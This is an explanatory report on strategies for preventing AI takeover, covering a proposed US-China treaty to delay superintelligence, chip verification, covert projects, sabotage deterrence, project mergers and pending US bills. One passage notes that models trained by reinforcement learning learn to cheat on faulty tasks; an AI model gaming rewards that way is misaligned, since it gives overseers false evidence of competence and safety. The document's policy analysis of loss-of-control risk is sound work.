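Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are personal estimates, but it is hard to dispute that Plan E is riskier than Plan A. Even so, Greenblatt thinks safety efforts should go mainly into Plans C and D, where the staff and managers of AI companies matter most.

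A company acting alone may have even less time than Plan C assumes. Anthropic's lead in November 2026 was perhaps six weeks. With the invented values in the earlier catch-up calculation, a two-month lead is too short even if rivals' research runs at its usual pace, while a nine-month lead is long enough until their research runs three times as fast.

The leader also has to choose when to pause. An obvious moment is just before its systems become too capable for it to control. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests going somewhat further, accepting some risk of losing control early on to leave more time for the most delicate step, handing the safety research over to AI. This makes sense if the handover is the more dangerous step, but a company in a race could also use the argument to justify continuing.

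### A treaty to buy ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in July 2026, describes in detail how governments might delay superintelligence by a decade. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The deal depends on controlling chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres, which would find an estimated 98.5 per cent of them. The chips then go to data centres that the other country can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. The first equipment would cost less than $10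 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, keep those systems inside secure data centres and set them to work on alignment. Companies publish all their research as they do it and withhold only the model weights. Rivals and academics can then spot dangerous experiments, and other companies and countries can catch up.

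The fictional US president has other options, labeled with letters that roughly match Greenblatt's. Plan D lets the companies race. Plan C uses the US lead over China to slow down, but its rules are light enough for the United States to stay ahead, so it delays progress by a few months at most. Under Plan B, the United States does the same but also sabotages Chinese AI. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development. In the short scenarios for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China check whether the United States is keeping its promises.

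Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that it would eventually break down and the race would resume. Alexander gives similar reasons for not extending Plan A far beyond a decade. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI would also need less and less equipment, until inspectors could no longer find it. But in a discussion of Plan A, Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that a shutdown might be even better than their proposal.

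The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Cheating

If inspectors miss 1.5 per cent of the chips, a government could gather those chips for a secret project. In one hypothetical case, China builds such a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and the project is estimated to need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

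That conclusion depends on how strongly computing power affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes one about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that took a leading company one year would take about 25 years with a hundredth of its computing power, but only five with a tenth. The hidden project could also read everyone else's published research, which would shorten both times. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

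Kokotajlo argues that if 100,000 hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, today's much larger data centres could do it in months, making a treaty even more urgent. This is a good reply to people who think a small secret project could succeed quickly, but it doesn't show that a treaty could be enforced. If small projects are that dangerous, Plan A may be both necessary and unworkable.

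Existing policy may be making verification harder. American export controls help preserve the US lead, but they also encourage smuggling, and a government that has lost track of the chips in its country cannot prove that it is obeying a treaty. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI would be difficult to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A treaty could therefore slow the training of new systems while leaving armies free to use existing ones against each other.

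### Collapse

Kokotajlo's warning about a race that restarts with more computing power applies to Plan A, which restrains software but lets countries keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. By Plan A's own rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

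The proposed measure is to let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. Chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or wreck the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory.

Davidson doubts that a country would do this in time, or at all. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its model weights elsewhere. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and losing most of its own computing power when the United States retaliated. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States has far more of them. In the story's version of 2040, China has more than half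 as much computing power as the United States, but after mutual destruction it would have only a tenth as much. The same fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would keep countries from enforcing the treaty.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying data centres would be enormous and thinks it should be, because otherwise countries might destroy each other's data centres over a trade dispute. He argues that if no other country found an American intelligence explosion frightening enough to stop, that would at least mean they thought it was probably safe. They could be wrong, and his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

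Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a contest without any human decision, much like the misclassified software update in the opening story.

Whether a treaty that might collapse is worth signing depends on how dangerous the world would be without one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the treaty holds and 90 per cent if it collapses. If the chance is 50 per cent when no treaty is signed, the treaty is worth signing as long as its chance of collapse is below about 53 per cent. If the chance without a treaty is 10 per cent, the chance of collapse has to be below about 6 per cent.

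Davidson supports a slowdown but would start with a treaty that limits chips and lets software improve slowly. If the treaty collapsed, countries would still have to build extra data centres before they could race at full speed. Adding chips later would also be easier than persuading countries to destroy them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The extra computing power in his version would also let developers use safer designs that run less efficiently. Davidson's version looks better to anyone who expects the treaty to fail, and Kokotajlo's to anyone who mainly fears new kinds of AI.

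### Publishing the research

*Total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the "beating heart" of Plan A. Openness should weaken the pressure to race, as it does in Gan's model, and it gives rival companies a reason to check each other's safety claims. A competitor that wants an experiment stopped will probably understand it, while an inspector who visits once a month may not.

The drawback is that every discovery spreads to people outside the treaty. One reader in the discussion with Kokotajlo and colleagues feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest equipment. That reader wanted Chinese and American inspectors in each other's laboratories, security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for leaks. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant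 pointed out that both governments would still learn the method and could use it in secret.

Secrecy would keep the method from criminals for a while but would not stop the two governments most able to exploit it. Publication works well as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre. If it no longer needed one, Plan A would have contributed to its uncontrolled spread, which inspectors could not reverse.

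### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals. If it loses control of the system, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. Its rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than let the state finish it. Expecting this, no state would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

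One example of an escalation ladder starts with spying. Next come hidden attacks, such as stealing model weights or spoiling a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. Physical strikes on the same targets follow, and attacks on unrelated targets come last. States could try to protect a project by building it underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

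To keep the threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect those centres. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as temporary, and hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards verified agreements.

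Whether the threat of sabotage prevents a contest depends on how clearly each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if a rival's project ends in disaster or domination, and 20 from retaliation if it sabotages the project. If sabotage always works, it is worth doing once the state thinks the probability of disaster or domination exceeds 20 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, the probability has to exceed 40 per cent. Milder retaliation makes the threat more believable, but it also encourages states to act on weaker suspicions. If the state expects to lose only 5 from retaliation and sabotage always works, any probability above 5 per cent is enough.

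In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for rival states to get in. This conflicts with protecting the weights from the most capable states, and theft of the weights is one of the steps in the sequence. Deterrence might therefore delay a contest but also spread the models. Barnett and Scher compare deterrence with three other approaches.

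| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt AI worldwide, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and the first row is the approach they recommend. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary halts because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. That criticism applies less to a halt with inspections, like the one Barnett and Scher propose.

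The threat of sabotage probably discourages a contest while progress is slow enough for states to investigate and complain before they act. During an intelligence explosion, when a week's delay might decide the outcome, the same threat would be much more likely to start one. It also does not address the race between American companies, which for now puts more immediate pressure on the leader than China does.

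### Merging projects

A merger removes competitors. In the 2013 race model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, and a single team would choose complete safety. But the model leaves out ordinary carelessness and assumes that nobody minds who controls the remaining team.

If all the merged companies are American, the merger may only turn a domestic race into an international one. The congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI wanted this kind of concentrated effort. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily see the site and that many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens. China would also have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished. Barnett and Scher agree that a national project carries a high risk of war, though they credit it with limiting the spread of dangerous models. There would be fewer sites to protect,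 but a single theft could expose all of the project's work.

Including China in the merger would reduce that danger. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the possibility of an international research consortium, which has interested policymakers less.

Any merger would still concentrate power, and alignment would make this worse in one respect, because a system that reliably obeys its owners gives them more power than one that does not. Kokotajlo worries that even two or three companies could sway elections through slight biases in their chatbots, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could eventually command armies of robots. He would have the Supreme Court or a congressional committee supervise the president's decisions about AI. Plan A deliberately lets more companies catch up rather than merging them. In most race models, having more competitors close behind the leader increases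 the danger. Plan A relies on the shared capability ceiling to prevent this, because a company that may not go above the ceiling gains little by cutting back on safety to reach it first.

### Limits that the companies agree on

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

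The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI's Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for an international body that could slow frontier development. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that in September, Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

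Pachocki also suggested perplexity as the measure for the November proposal. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were always guessing among eight equally likely options. A single number like this is attractive because companies could write it into an agreement.

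Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for limits. It misses much of what makes models capable, and companies could easily game it. A limit based on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text. Models also learn to cheat through this training when the tasks are faulty, so the limit might encourage the training most likely to produce reckless systems.

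Kaplan's objections apply only to the measure the proposal uses. Companies could still be required to show adequate safeguards before their systems passed a certain level on a range of tests, although developers would then argue about which tests to include. Enforcement is a harder problem. Rivals can test each other's public models, but they have to rely on each other's claims about unreleased ones, which may already be in use for consequential work. And a limit that only American companies accept would not bind Chinese developers or anyone running an open-weight model.

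### Bills before Congress

Governments could compel companies to wait. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer must do before deploying a system.

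Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government step in when it considered a model dangerous, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the most direct check on early commercial release. However, that approval would come too late for a system that causes harm before release, as in the Hugging Face attack.

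The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do more about internal use by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Like the liability in Tan's model, this would put a cost on the developer that deploys. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and if AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, developers would by then have made as much progress as they used to make in three years.

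A power to block models has drawbacks, as Anthropic's customers found during the June shutdown. Strict approval rules might also lead companies to use new models internally for longer before releasing them, which would widen the gap between what developers know and what the public can see.

Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule for the United States to adopt before it negotiates with China. Companies would use at most 20 per cent of their computing power for research and training, which he guesses now take about half, and the rest to serve customers. He thinks this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent and that even a government with few experts could enforce it. China would gain little on the United States if, as he believes, most Chinese progress comes from copying American work. If he is wrong, the rule would shorten the American lead and increase the pressure to deploy early.
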